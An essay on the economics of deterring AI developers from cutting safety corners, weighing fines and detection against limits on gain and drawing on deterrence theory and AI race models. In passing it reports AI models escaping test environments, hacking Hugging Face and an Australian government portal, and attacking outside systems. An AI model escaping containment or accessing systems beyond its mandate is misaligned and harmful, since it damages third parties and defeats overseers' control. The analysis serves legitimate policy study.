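# Deterring Unsafe Shortcuts at AI Developers: Penalties and Detection Compared with Reducing the Gain

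## What a safety shortcut earns, and two ways to discourage it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Several US state laws define them by compute (the computing power used to train a model), with a threshold of 10^26 operations. For safety, these companies test new models for dangerous abilities in a closed environment, add safeguards before releasing the models to customers, and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. This work takes money and, more importantly, time.

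A developer takes a shortcut when it skips, shortens or weakens a safety measure to save time or money or to keep pace with rivals. Regulators have two ways to discourage that. They can make the shortcut more costly, through fines, liability and a higher chance of catching the developer. Or they can reduce the gain from it, by limiting what the developer can build, sell or keep. It isn't obvious which works better when the developers are a few very rich companies in a hurry, and most of the evidence comes from outside AI.

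### Four kinds of shortcut

The simplest shortcut is to test for less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers of OpenAI's o3 model had only days, whereas GPT-4 had been tested for six months. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which relayed the report, people involved found the testing less thorough and attributed the rush to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That could be true, and a shorter test is not always worse. But automation wouldn't resolve a former employee's complaint that OpenAI tested intermediate versions of a model instead of the one it released, though OpenAI says the two are nearly identical.

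A developer can also release a model without the safeguards it promised. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A month later, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that rule with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI itself rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group read the framework as requiring special protections against a misbehaving model at that risk level, which OpenAI did not seem to have put in place. OpenAI says the protections apply only if the model can also work alone over long periods, and it judged that this one could not. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it has only proxies for such autonomy, not a definitive test. The violation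 remains an allegation, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Weak containment during experiments is harder for outsiders to see. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, two employees warned executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The newspaper saw the warnings, but the claim that no extra security followed comes from the employees. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's allegation that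 the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Another shortcut is to report an incident late or incompletely. On June 18, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending hacked an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the agency on September 10, 84 days later by the count in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Agency staff checked that inbox once a day, which added a short delay. The company apologised. In a statement quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI se disculpó con Australia por el acceso no autorizado* (2026), it said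 it had wanted to send a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. On incomplete reporting, California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

OpenAI appears in all four examples, partly because reporters and prosecutors have investigated it the most. It has the largest known number of such incidents. But The New York Times noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems.

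### Where the gain comes from

The gain from a shortcut is what a developer earns beyond what it would have earned by acting safely. If acting safely would have delayed a model by two months, the gain is the revenue from those two months, plus any later revenue the developer would have lost for good because of the delay. The rest of the model's revenue is not part of the gain, because the developer would have earned it anyway.

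The first gain from a safety shortcut is revenue. If a model will bring in $100 million a month until a successor replaces it on a fixed date, skipping two months of tests earns the developer $200 million that it could not recover later. If testing would also delay the successor by two months, the sales would mostly be postponed rather than lost, so the gain is smaller.

Market position can matter more than the sales themselves. Nolan reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was part of OpenAI's effort to win back its lead in AI coding. A developer that expects customers to settle with whoever is ahead will highly value launching a few weeks earlier. Investors also look at market position. California companies drew $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Nobody can say how much of that money depended on any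 one launch date, but a company raising capital on this scale has a lot to lose if it looks slow.

The last part of the gain is faster research. A new model can speed up the developer's own research before any customer sees it, so conditions on public release don't reduce this part of the gain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. A developer that had such a model three months before its rivals would fit six months of research into those three, and would begin the next model with that lead.

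The developer weighs these gains only against the harm that it expects to pay for itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit by Bonta's office, similarly argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

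### What rivals do to a promise

Anthropic's recent history shows how competition changes the incentives even for a company that promotes itself as cautious. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge.

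The replacement depends on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until it can too. Anthropic has not committed to pause when rivals are close and careless, which is when the temptation to take a shortcut is greatest.

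Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic may have been rationalizing its way out of a burdensome promise, but in its post on the change, Anthropic (2026) also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic also writes in the policy that the situation it worries about "has not yet arisen."

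Anthropic announced the revision openly and broke no rule that anyone has identified, so the revision isn't itself a shortcut. But it exposes a weakness in laws that hold developers to their own frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 to Nolan as requiring little more than a voluntary plan that the company may change as needed but may not violate or lie about. A developer under pressure can therefore promise less. Anthropic's preferred remedy is for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, which would remove much of what any one of them could gain by going first.

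### When a shortcut pays

Write g for the gain, p for the probability that someone detects and punishes the violation, and F for the size of the penalty. A developer that cares only about money takes the shortcut when

g > pF

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Someone who compares the two sides breaks a rule only if the profit is greater than the likely punishment, given the odds of getting caught. This idea comes from the economics of crime, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) restates it for AI agents.

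In the earlier example, the shortcut earns $200 million. With a 10% chance of punishment, a fine of $500 million has an expected cost of only $50 million, so the shortcut is still profitable. The break-even fine is g divided by p, or $2 billion. If better detection raises the chance of punishment to 50%, the break-even fine falls to $400 million. A smaller gain also lowers it. If the shortcut earns $50 million, a fine of $500 million is enough even with a 10% chance of punishment.

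Since p can't go above one, a penalty smaller than the gain never deters this kind of developer, however good the detection. This is a concern with SB 53, because Nolan says its penalties might run into millions of dollars, while a few weeks' lead could be worth far more. But F includes damages, lost customers and a court order to change how the company works, as well as the fine.

One approach to deterrence raises p or F. The other lowers g.

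| Approach | What it changes | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties and detection | Raises p | Audits, inspections, duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers |
| Penalties and detection | Raises F | Fines, liability for damage, court orders to change practices |
| Reducing the gain | Lowers g | Compute caps, conditions on deployment, limits on growth, subsidies for safety work |
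| Partly both | Raises F and lowers g | Disgorgement |

Subsidies belong in that list because the gain is the difference between what a developer gets from cutting corners and what it gets from acting safely. Paying for safety narrows that difference, just as a cap does. The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed mostly take the other approach. They centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These are mainly ways to find out what a developer did.

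Disgorgement is a court order to give up profits that came from a violation, and California is seeking one against OpenAI. Like a penalty, it applies only if the state catches the developer and wins, but it also resembles a gain-reducing measure because its size is the gain. With disgorgement on top of a fine, the shortcut is profitable on average when (1 − p)g > pF, where p is the chance of punishment, g is the gain and F is the fine. At a 10% chance of punishment, the developer still keeps 90% of the gain on average, so disgorgement without a fine or better detection leaves the shortcut profitable. Disgorgement also works badly on research progress, which a company can't hand back.

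In deterrence research, certainty is p, the probability that the authorities detect and punish a violation, and severity is F, the size of the penalty. The developer acts on its own estimate of certainty, which may be inaccurate. Speed is the time between the violation and the punishment. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July and California filed suit in mid-November, which is quick for a lawsuit, but a judgment could easily come after newer models have replaced the ones in question. By then the developer will have spent or reinvested what it earned. A distant penalty also weighs less when the developer decides whether to take the shortcut.

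Specific deterrence is a punishment's effect on the company that receives it, and general deterrence is its effect on everyone else who hears about it. There are so few frontier developers that all of them will follow any large case closely, so a single judgment might have an unusually strong general effect. Having so few developers also means that regulators will have few cases to learn from.

### Error and ignorance

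The condition g > pF describes a company that weighs its gain against the expected penalty, but many safety failures don't begin with that calculation. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, including an alert from a monitoring tool on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A missed alert may be human error, but the executives who had read a warning and put the release date first were making a choice.

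Both can occur in one incident. Emails in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI's security team had written up the Australian breach by August 12, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. The company apparently didn't know about the breach for most of the eight weeks before that date, then knew and waited for four weeks after it. A fine for late reporting applies directly to the four-week wait, but it affects the earlier eight weeks only if it leads the company to look sooner.

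Even closer testing sometimes fails to show how risky a model is, and no penalty can make a developer act on knowledge that nobody has. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

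Incentives do affect honest error indirectly, through budgets. A company that expects to pay for accidents will hire more people to watch the monitors. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI before he resigned, thinks the problem is a culture that "sprints from one launch to the next," as quoted in Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. He wants the layers of redundancy that nuclear plants and airports use, so that inevitable human mistakes don't end in disaster, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

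Heavy penalties can discourage a company from looking for violations or recording the ones it finds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours as one answer. Under these, a company that finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and fixes it can receive a smaller penalty or none, except in serious or bad-faith cases. This makes penalties less severe in exchange for more certain detection. Limits on compute or deployment avoid the problem in a different way, because they restrict careless companies as much as calculating ones.

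### The available evidence

Economists have worked out in theory when fines and limits should work, and a smaller group of researchers has built formal models of AI races. Criminologists have measured how offenders respond to the certainty and severity of punishment. Studies of companies in other industries cover fines, inspections and profit limits. Many are natural experiments, in which a policy change affected some firms and not others. Evidence from AI itself includes new laws, a few lawsuits and the developers' own accounts of what went wrong.

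*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) comes fairly close to a direct comparison. It presents a theoretical model of an AI provider and the firms that pay to use its system. In the model, audits and fines raise safety spending without public money, but they cut the profits from adopting AI and so may slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but the regulator has to fund them. The firms in this model are all alike by assumption, and the paper doesn't measure how any real developer behaved. Data on real developers will take time, because SB 53 only took effect in January 2026.

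## What economic theory says about fines and gains

In their survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, the law-and-economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell (2005) credit the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham with working out in 1789 that a fine should rise as the chance of detection falls. They write that economists then paid little attention to the subject until 1968, when Gary Becker of the University of Chicago published an article that led to hundreds of others.

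Suppose a developer can skip two months of safety tests on a new model. The model earns $200 million a month until a successor replaces it on a fixed date one year after the earliest possible launch. It earns $2 billion over ten months with the tests and $2.4 billion over twelve months without them, so the gain from skipping them, g, is $400 million. If the chance of punishment, p, is 10%, the break-even fine is $4 billion. This invented example holds rivals' behaviour fixed, but in a race the gain also depends on what competitors do.

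### A high fine in place of costly detection

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, a reprint of the 1968 article), Becker assumed that offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary, so it extends easily to companies.

Becker then asked how much a society should spend on enforcement. Catching and punishing offenders requires paying police, investigators and judges. A fine costs society almost nothing, because it only moves money from the offender to the public. A state can therefore spend less on detection and raise the fine to compensate. In the example, the expected cost to the offender is $400 million whether the fine is $4 billion with a 10% chance of punishment, $8 billion with a 5% chance or $40 billion with a 1% chance, but the last option requires far fewer inspectors.

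Polinsky and Shavell conclude from this argument that if offenders care only about average outcomes, the best fine takes everything the offender owns, and the state keeps detection low. They also find that the state should tolerate some violations. When the expected penalty equals the harm, the offenders it only just deters would have gained about as much as the harm they would have caused. Letting a few of them go ahead causes very little net loss to society and saves money on enforcement.

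This would suit an AI regulator with few engineers, but it assumes that p stays the same when F rises. Polinsky and Shavell note that p might fall, because juries may hesitate to convict when the punishment is very severe and offenders may work harder to avoid detection. If doubling the fine to $8 billion halves the chance of punishment to 5%, the larger fine deters no better, because the expected fine is still $400 million.

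Self-reporting is a cheaper way to find violations. The dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) explains how a regulator can encourage it without giving up much deterrence. A developer that took the shortcut and stays silent faces a 10% chance of a $4 billion fine, an expected loss of $400 million. If the regulator offers a fine of $390 million for coming forward, the developer does slightly better by confessing, and the expected penalty for the shortcut falls by only $10 million. The regulator saves the cost of an investigation and may hear about a problem early enough to limit the damage. But the offer works only if the developer believes the threat of a $4 billion fine for staying silent.

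### How large the fine should be

The break-even fine is the smallest one that stops this shortcut. Polinsky and Shavell instead recommend a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of punishment, or h/p. The expected penalty then equals the harm, so the developer has to weigh its gain against the damage to everyone else.

Suppose that skipping the tests causes $1 billion of expected harm to other people. The recommended fine is $10 billion. If the developer skipped the tests, it would gain $400 million but expect to pay $1 billion in fines, so it runs them. Now suppose that the tests are nearly redundant, so skipping them causes only $100 million of expected harm. The fine falls to $1 billion and the expected payment to $100 million, so the developer skips the tests. Under this theory, that is the right result because the gain from launching earlier exceeds the expected harm. The regulator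 never has to find out what the shortcut was worth to the developer, which is an advantage over a fine that depends on the gain.

Not everyone agrees that an offender's gain should count as a benefit to society. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a reprint of a 1970 article, doubted that society puts any value on what a murderer or an arsonist gets from the crime. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the gain doesn't count, society would want more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. The gain from an AI shortcut is partly a benefit to society. Customers get a useful model two months earlier, but some of the developer's extra revenue is taken from rivals and isn't new wealth.

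Stigler had another reason to reject the largest possible fine for every offence. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Economists call the extra deterrence against a worse offence marginal deterrence. A flat $40 billion fine would provide none. A developer that had already skipped a week of tests would face the same fine if it skipped the rest and hid an incident too. Stigler concluded that the expected penalty has to rise with the expected gain. If skipping four months of tests earns $800 million and the chance of punishment is 10%, the fine has to be at least $8 billion.

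To leave room for higher fines for the worst violations, the regulator may have to set fines for small ones too low to deter anyone. Polinsky and Shavell suggest avoiding this by looking harder for the worst violations. For instance, a regulator could assign most of its investigators to concealed incidents and fewer to late paperwork.

Stigler also listed what a society can control to reduce offences, including penalties, detection and the cost of committing the offence. For example, a government can make banknotes more complicated so that successful counterfeits cost more to produce. This discourages counterfeiters even if the police never catch one, and it corresponds to lowering g in the AI example.

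### Raising p, raising F and lowering g

Suppose the fine is $2 billion, half the break-even level. The developer expects to pay $200 million for a $400 million gain, so it takes the shortcut. A regulator could stop it by doubling the chance of punishment, doubling the fine or halving the gain.

| Policy | Gain | Chance of punishment | Fine | Expected penalty | Expected profit from the shortcut |
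|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $400 million | 10% | $2 billion | $200 million | $200 million |
| Double p | $400 million | 20% | $2 billion | $400 million | $0 |
| Double F | $400 million | 10% | $4 billion | $400 million | $0 |
| Halve g | $200 million | 10% | $2 billion | $200 million | $0 |

All three changes bring the developer exactly to break-even, so a risk-neutral developer, one that cares only about average outcomes, would respond to them in the same way. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* quotes the economist Gordon Tullock making the same point about prison. He asked why a criminal should care whether he faces a one-in-100 chance of one year or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten.

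All three changes reach that point, but smaller changes differ in their effects. A 10% cut in the gain takes $40 million off the profit from the shortcut, while a 10% increase in the fine takes off only $20 million. When penalties are so weak that a shortcut is profitable, its gain is larger than its expected penalty, so each percentage point off the gain reduces that profit more than a percentage point added to the fine, though it may also cost the public much more.

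### What breaks the equivalence

A legal cap on fines is the simplest problem. If the maximum fine is $1 billion, the regulator needs a 40% chance of punishment to stop the $400 million shortcut. If the cap is below $400 million, even certain detection is not enough, so the regulator has to lower the gain or rely on damages to make up the difference.

Bankruptcy caps penalties even where the law sets no limit. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied people and companies that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

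Frontier developers are much richer than that utility, but they could also cause more damage. Suppose the developer in the example has $60 billion in assets, and its model could cause a $200 billion disaster. The tests would cut the chance of this from 1% to 0.5%. That would prevent $1 billion of expected harm for $400 million in lost revenue, so the developer ought to run them. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, but it can lose at most $60 billion. The tests would therefore reduce its expected liability by only 0.5% of $60 billion, or $300 million. This is less than the $400 million they would cost, so the developer skips them.

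Shavell found that a negligence rule does better here. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it didn't take proper care, so running the tests frees it from the whole 1% risk of losing $60 billion. Avoiding that risk is worth $600 million, so the developer runs the tests. If its assets were below $40 billion, it would skip the tests under either rule.

The regulator can also punish the dangerous act without waiting for the disaster. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this requires smaller penalties, because the expected harm from an act is less than the harm if the accident happens. With a 10% chance of detection, the right fine for skipping the tests is $10 billion, which this developer could pay, though it could not pay for a $200 billion disaster.

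Another of Shavell's remedies is compulsory insurance, which makes the company pay a premium that reflects the expected harm, even if the company could never cover the worst case itself. But if the insurer can't tell how careful its customer is, full cover removes the customer's reason to be careful. Judging whether a developer tested a model properly is harder than checking whether a factory has sprinklers, so insurance could make the problem of unsafe shortcuts worse.

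The effect of a fine also depends on attitudes to risk. Becker showed that for people who dislike risk, a rare, huge fine is a stronger deterrent than a frequent, small one with the same average cost. The opposite is true for people who like risk. A developer that thinks second place is worthless may act like someone who likes risk, since it expects to fail anyway if it launches late.

*Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* argues that policymakers can ignore these differences because they set policy for a whole population, not for individuals. That is reasonable for burglars in a whole country, but less convincing for a handful of frontier developers, where one company unusually willing to take risks could do most of the damage.

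If the developer can earn 15% a year on its money, a $4 billion fine paid in five years costs it about $2 billion in today's terms. The expected penalty falls to about $200 million, and the regulator needs a fine of about $8 billion to offset the delay. A court could also offset it by adding interest from the date of the violation. A rule that prevents the early launch takes effect immediately, so it doesn't need this correction.

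The people who decide to launch usually don't pay the fine. In theory, the right fine still works because it leads the company to write contracts and supervise its staff to prevent violations. But an employee can't lose more than he has. Suppose an executive gets a $10 million bonus for launching on time and would lose $30 million in pay and shares if the authorities caught the company. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, he expects to lose $3 million, so he takes the shortcut even if shareholders can expect to lose far more than they gain. Polinsky and Shavell think prison can be worthwhile in such cases, since financial penalties alone can't deter the employee. Blocking the launch also works, as long as the company doesn't pay the bonus anyway.

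The regulator also has to guess the developer's gain and the chance of detection, p. If it believes the shortcut is worth $200 million, it will set the fine at $2 billion, half of what it needs. It doesn't know p either, because there is no count of undetected violations. If the developer thinks the chance of detection is 5%, the break-even fine is $8 billion, whatever the true chance is. Polinsky and Shavell warn that a regulator can spend more on detection for some time before offenders notice.

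Courts make mistakes as well. Suppose the authorities are equally likely to investigate a careful developer and a careless one, and that courts clear 20% of the guilty and punish 10% of the innocent. A careful developer now expects to pay something too, so taking the shortcut adds less to its expected penalty. Write a for the share of the guilty that courts clear and c for the share of the innocent that they punish. The shortcut pays when

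g > (1 − a − c)pF

Here the right-hand side is 70% of pF, so the break-even fine rises from $4 billion to about $5.7 billion. Vague safety standards probably make both kinds of mistake more common.

### Why disgorgement alone fails

Disgorgement seems to fit the punishment to the gain automatically, but a court can order it only against developers that the authorities catch. With probability p, the developer gives up g and ends with nothing. Otherwise it keeps g. Its expected profit is

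p × 0 + (1 − p) × g = (1 − p)g

The developer's expected gain from the shortcut is $360 million at a 10% chance of punishment, $200 million at 50%, and still $4 million at 99%. Even if it is punished, it ends up where it would have been if it had run the tests, so it loses nothing by trying the shortcut.

The repair is to take a multiple of the gain. If the court orders the developer to pay m times g, the expected payment is pmg. Setting this equal to g gives

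m = 1/p

At a 10% chance of punishment, the multiplier is ten and the payment is $4 billion, the same as the break-even fine. The court could reach that total by taking the $400 million gain and adding a fine of $3.6 billion. A smaller multiplier deters only if detection is better. For example, a US racketeering law allows fines of up to twice the gross profits from an offence. A payment of twice the gain deters a risk-neutral offender only if the chance of punishment is above 50%.

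Even with the right multiplier, a penalty based on the gain can fail if the court slightly underestimates that gain. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an act that earns someone $1,000 in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (1993 working paper, published in a journal in 1994). If the court puts the gain at $950, the offender keeps $50 and goes ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A penalty equal to the harm would still deter him if the court got the harm badly wrong, because the harm is much larger than the gain.

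They also compare penalties equal to the gain with penalties equal to the harm in a hypothetical population of a million people, with gains and harms spread evenly between $1 and $100. Courts misjudge both gains and harms by up to a dollar, and people know in advance how the court will err in their case. Gain-based penalties then lose 32% of the social benefit that a perfect system would produce, while harm-based penalties lose less than 1%. Even if courts misjudge the harm by up to $25, harm-based penalties lose only 4%.

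This argument is strong when the harm far exceeds the gain and courts can roughly estimate the harm. In the AI example, the regulator could underestimate the $1 billion harm by up to 60%, and the fine would still deter. But an estimate of how much a skipped test adds to the risk of a disaster could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The developer's accounts at least show its revenue. Polinsky and Shavell also note that the gain is sometimes easier to calculate, as when a company saves money by not installing pollution controls.

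They suggest a compromise of charging the gain plus a margin for error. If a court estimates the $400 million gain at $380 million and multiplies it by ten, the expected penalty is $380 million and the shortcut still earns the developer $20 million. With an extra 25%, the expected penalty is $475 million, so the developer runs the tests.

### Limiting the gain in advance

All these penalties apply only after someone finds and proves a violation. A limit on compute, deployment or growth can apply before one occurs. Polinsky and Shavell make a related point about incapacitation, their term for the state removing someone's ability to cause harm, for instance by taking away a business's right to operate in a market. The right size for such a measure doesn't depend on p, the probability of catching offenders, so there is no need to divide by it.

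Someone still has to enforce the limit, because a developer can break it in secret. A limit is therefore most useful when breaking it is easier to detect than skipping a test. Everyone can see a public launch, but training runs and the use of a new model inside the company are harder to check.

The main objection is that a limit also applies to developers that would have been careful anyway. Suppose a regulator lets each developer serve only half of its potential customers. A careful developer now earns $1 billion instead of $2 billion, and one that skips the tests earns $1.2 billion instead of $2.4 billion. The gain from the shortcut falls to $200 million, so a $2 billion fine with a 10% chance of punishment is just enough to deter it. But every careful developer has lost $1 billion, and half the customers can't use the model.

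Whether a flat limit is worthwhile depends on how many developers would have taken the shortcut and how much harm they would have done. If one of five developers would cut corners, the limit costs the five a total of about $5 billion in revenue to prevent $1 billion of expected harm. That is a bad deal, although revenue is only a rough measure of what society loses. If the expected harm were $20 billion, the limit would probably be worthwhile. The case for a flat limit is therefore strongest when the possible harm is so large that no developer could pay for it.

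### Limits that lift when a developer shows its model is safe

A limit costs careful developers much less if they can get out of it. Shavell briefly discusses safety rules that a company must follow before starting a risky activity, and says they help even if the company could never pay for an accident. His example shows why this could work.

Suppose the developer cannot launch until it shows the regulator good test results. If it runs the tests, it launches after two months and earns $2 billion, as before. If it skips them, it can never launch and earns nothing. Skipping the tests, which used to earn it an extra $400 million, now costs it $2 billion.

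That assumes the regulator never makes a mistake. Suppose the developer applies immediately with weak evidence, and the regulator wrongly approves the application with probability q. If the regulator refuses, the developer runs the tests and launches two months later, when a careful developer would have launched. It loses nothing by trying, which is also the flaw in disgorgement.

A refusal therefore has to cost the developer something. One option is an extra wait of d months before it may launch, which costs it $200 million a month. The shortcut stops paying when the expected cost of the wait is greater than the expected gain from a wrong approval:

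(1 − q) × $200 million × d > q × $400 million

This simplifies to d > 2q/(1 − q). The wait has to be longer than half a month if the regulator wrongly approves 20% of weak applications, two months if it approves 50%, and eight months if it approves 80%.

The wait works like a fine, and the chance of refusal like p. But the regulator reviews every application, so it should catch weak evidence more often than it would find a skipped test later. It also doesn't have to recover money that the developer has already spent. The developer, which knows the most about its model, has a reason to produce evidence instead of hiding it.

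Conditional limits have their own problems. If nobody knows how to show that a model is safe, the regulator never lifts the limit, and careful developers lose as much as they would under a flat limit. Anthropic's ambiguous results on biological risk suggest that this could happen. If the regulator refuses a safe model, each month of delay costs the developer $200 million, and its customers go without the model. Developers may also learn to pass the regulator's tests without making their models safer. To reduce the gain from faster research, the regulator would have to apply a condition before the developer uses the model internally, and violations are harder to see at that stage.

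Shavell also points out that a company that follows the safety rules doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may still do too much of the risky activity. If a tested model has a 0.5% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion for each model released. Strict liability would make the developer take account of that harm, at least up to the value of its assets. Shavell thought a combination of remedies would probably work best, because each one is imperfect.

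## What models of AI races predict

The gain from a shortcut was a fixed sum in the examples so far, but in a race it depends on what rivals do. Skipping the tests may decide which company wins the market when a careful rival is about to launch a similar model, and running them may mean losing the market altogether to a rival that has skipped its own. A developer can therefore have a reason to cut corners whatever it expects its rivals to do, even if all developers would be better off if everyone ran the tests.

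Researchers study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions. A growing literature has followed "Racing to the precipice," a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a 2023 review by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, reports that the risk depends on what developers know about each other's capabilities, how far ahead the leader is, and how safety work affects both speed and danger. In one 2022 working paper it cites, publishing developers' capabilities reduces risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. In another, a leader that is far enough ahead has a reason to share some technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race.

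None of the papers discussed here fits its model to data on real developers. The numbers in the models are assumptions, so the models are useful mainly for showing which conditions make a policy work and how sensitive its effect is to those conditions.

### A race between two developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simple model of a race that several later papers reuse. Two developers need to complete W rounds of work. In each round, they share a market benefit b in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also wins a large prize B, which they split if they finish together.

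A safe developer pays a cost c in each round and works at a speed of 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and works at a higher speed, s, so it finishes in W/s rounds. But with probability r, a disaster wipes out everything it has earned. Also, in each round, with probability q, someone discovers that it is taking unsafe shortcuts. Customers then avoid its products for that round, so it loses its share of b.

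The paper's usual values are b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. In its main example of a short race, W is 100 and q is 50%. With a 60% risk of disaster, each developer earns the following per round, on average:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | B/(2W) + b/2 − c = 51 | b[q + (1 − q)/(s + 1)] − c = 1.8 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − r)[sB/W + (1 − q)sb/(s + 1)] = 60.5 | (1 − r)[sB/(2W) + (1 − q²)b/2] = 30.6 |

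An unsafe developer that faces a safe rival finishes in about 67 rounds and wins the whole prize, which is worth 150 per round. Detection halves the value of its market share from 2.4 to 1.2 per round, which brings its total to 151.2. It keeps this total only if it avoids a disaster, which it does 40% of the time, so it earns an average of 60.5 per round.

This race is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that cuts corners earns 60.5 instead of 51 against a safe rival, and 30.6 instead of 1.8 against an unsafe one. Cutting corners is therefore better for each developer whatever its rival does, but if both do it, each earns 30.6 instead of the 51 it would have earned if both had worked safely.

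### When safe developers win

Han and colleagues then imagine a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. The strategy that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, known as the risk-dominant strategy, is more likely to take over. Across one race against each kind of rival, the safe strategy earns 51 + 1.8 = 52.8 and the unsafe strategy earns 91.1, so developers learn to cut corners.

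When the prize is much larger than the benefit from each round, only the speed advantage and the risk of disaster matter. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if

r > 1 − 1/s

and the safe strategy tends to spread if

r > 1 − 1/(3s)

With a speed advantage of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. If the risk is above 78%, developers work safely out of self-interest. Between 33% and 78%, which the paper calls the dilemma zone, they would all be better off working safely but cut corners anyway. Below 33%, the innovation zone, they cut corners and earn more on average by doing so. The paper concludes that in a short race, a regulator should enforce safety only in the dilemma zone.

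The dilemma zone grows with the number of competitors because a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that cuts corners, and that developer wins the prize. With five developers, working safely is better for the group at any risk of disaster above 33%, but the safe strategy spreads only if the risk is above 94%.

Han and colleagues tested a strategy in which a developer works safely at first and then copies its rival's last move. Such retaliation protects cooperation in many repeated games, but it makes almost no difference in a short race, because the careless developer already has a decisive lead by the time the careful one responds.

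### More detection or a smaller prize

The model allows the two approaches to deterrence to be compared because q and B can be changed separately. The table gives the risk of disaster above which the safe strategy spreads, calculated from the paper's formulas with its usual values. A lower threshold means developers work safely in more situations.

| Policy | Short race (100 rounds) | Long race (1 million rounds) |
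|---|---|---|
| No detection | 77.5% | 64% |
| 50% detection | 76.8% | 0% |
| Certain detection | 76.0% | 0% |
| 50% detection, prize cut by half | 75.9% | 0% |
| 50% detection, prize cut by 90% | 69.0% | 0% |
| 50% detection, prize cut by 99% | 33.3% | 0% |

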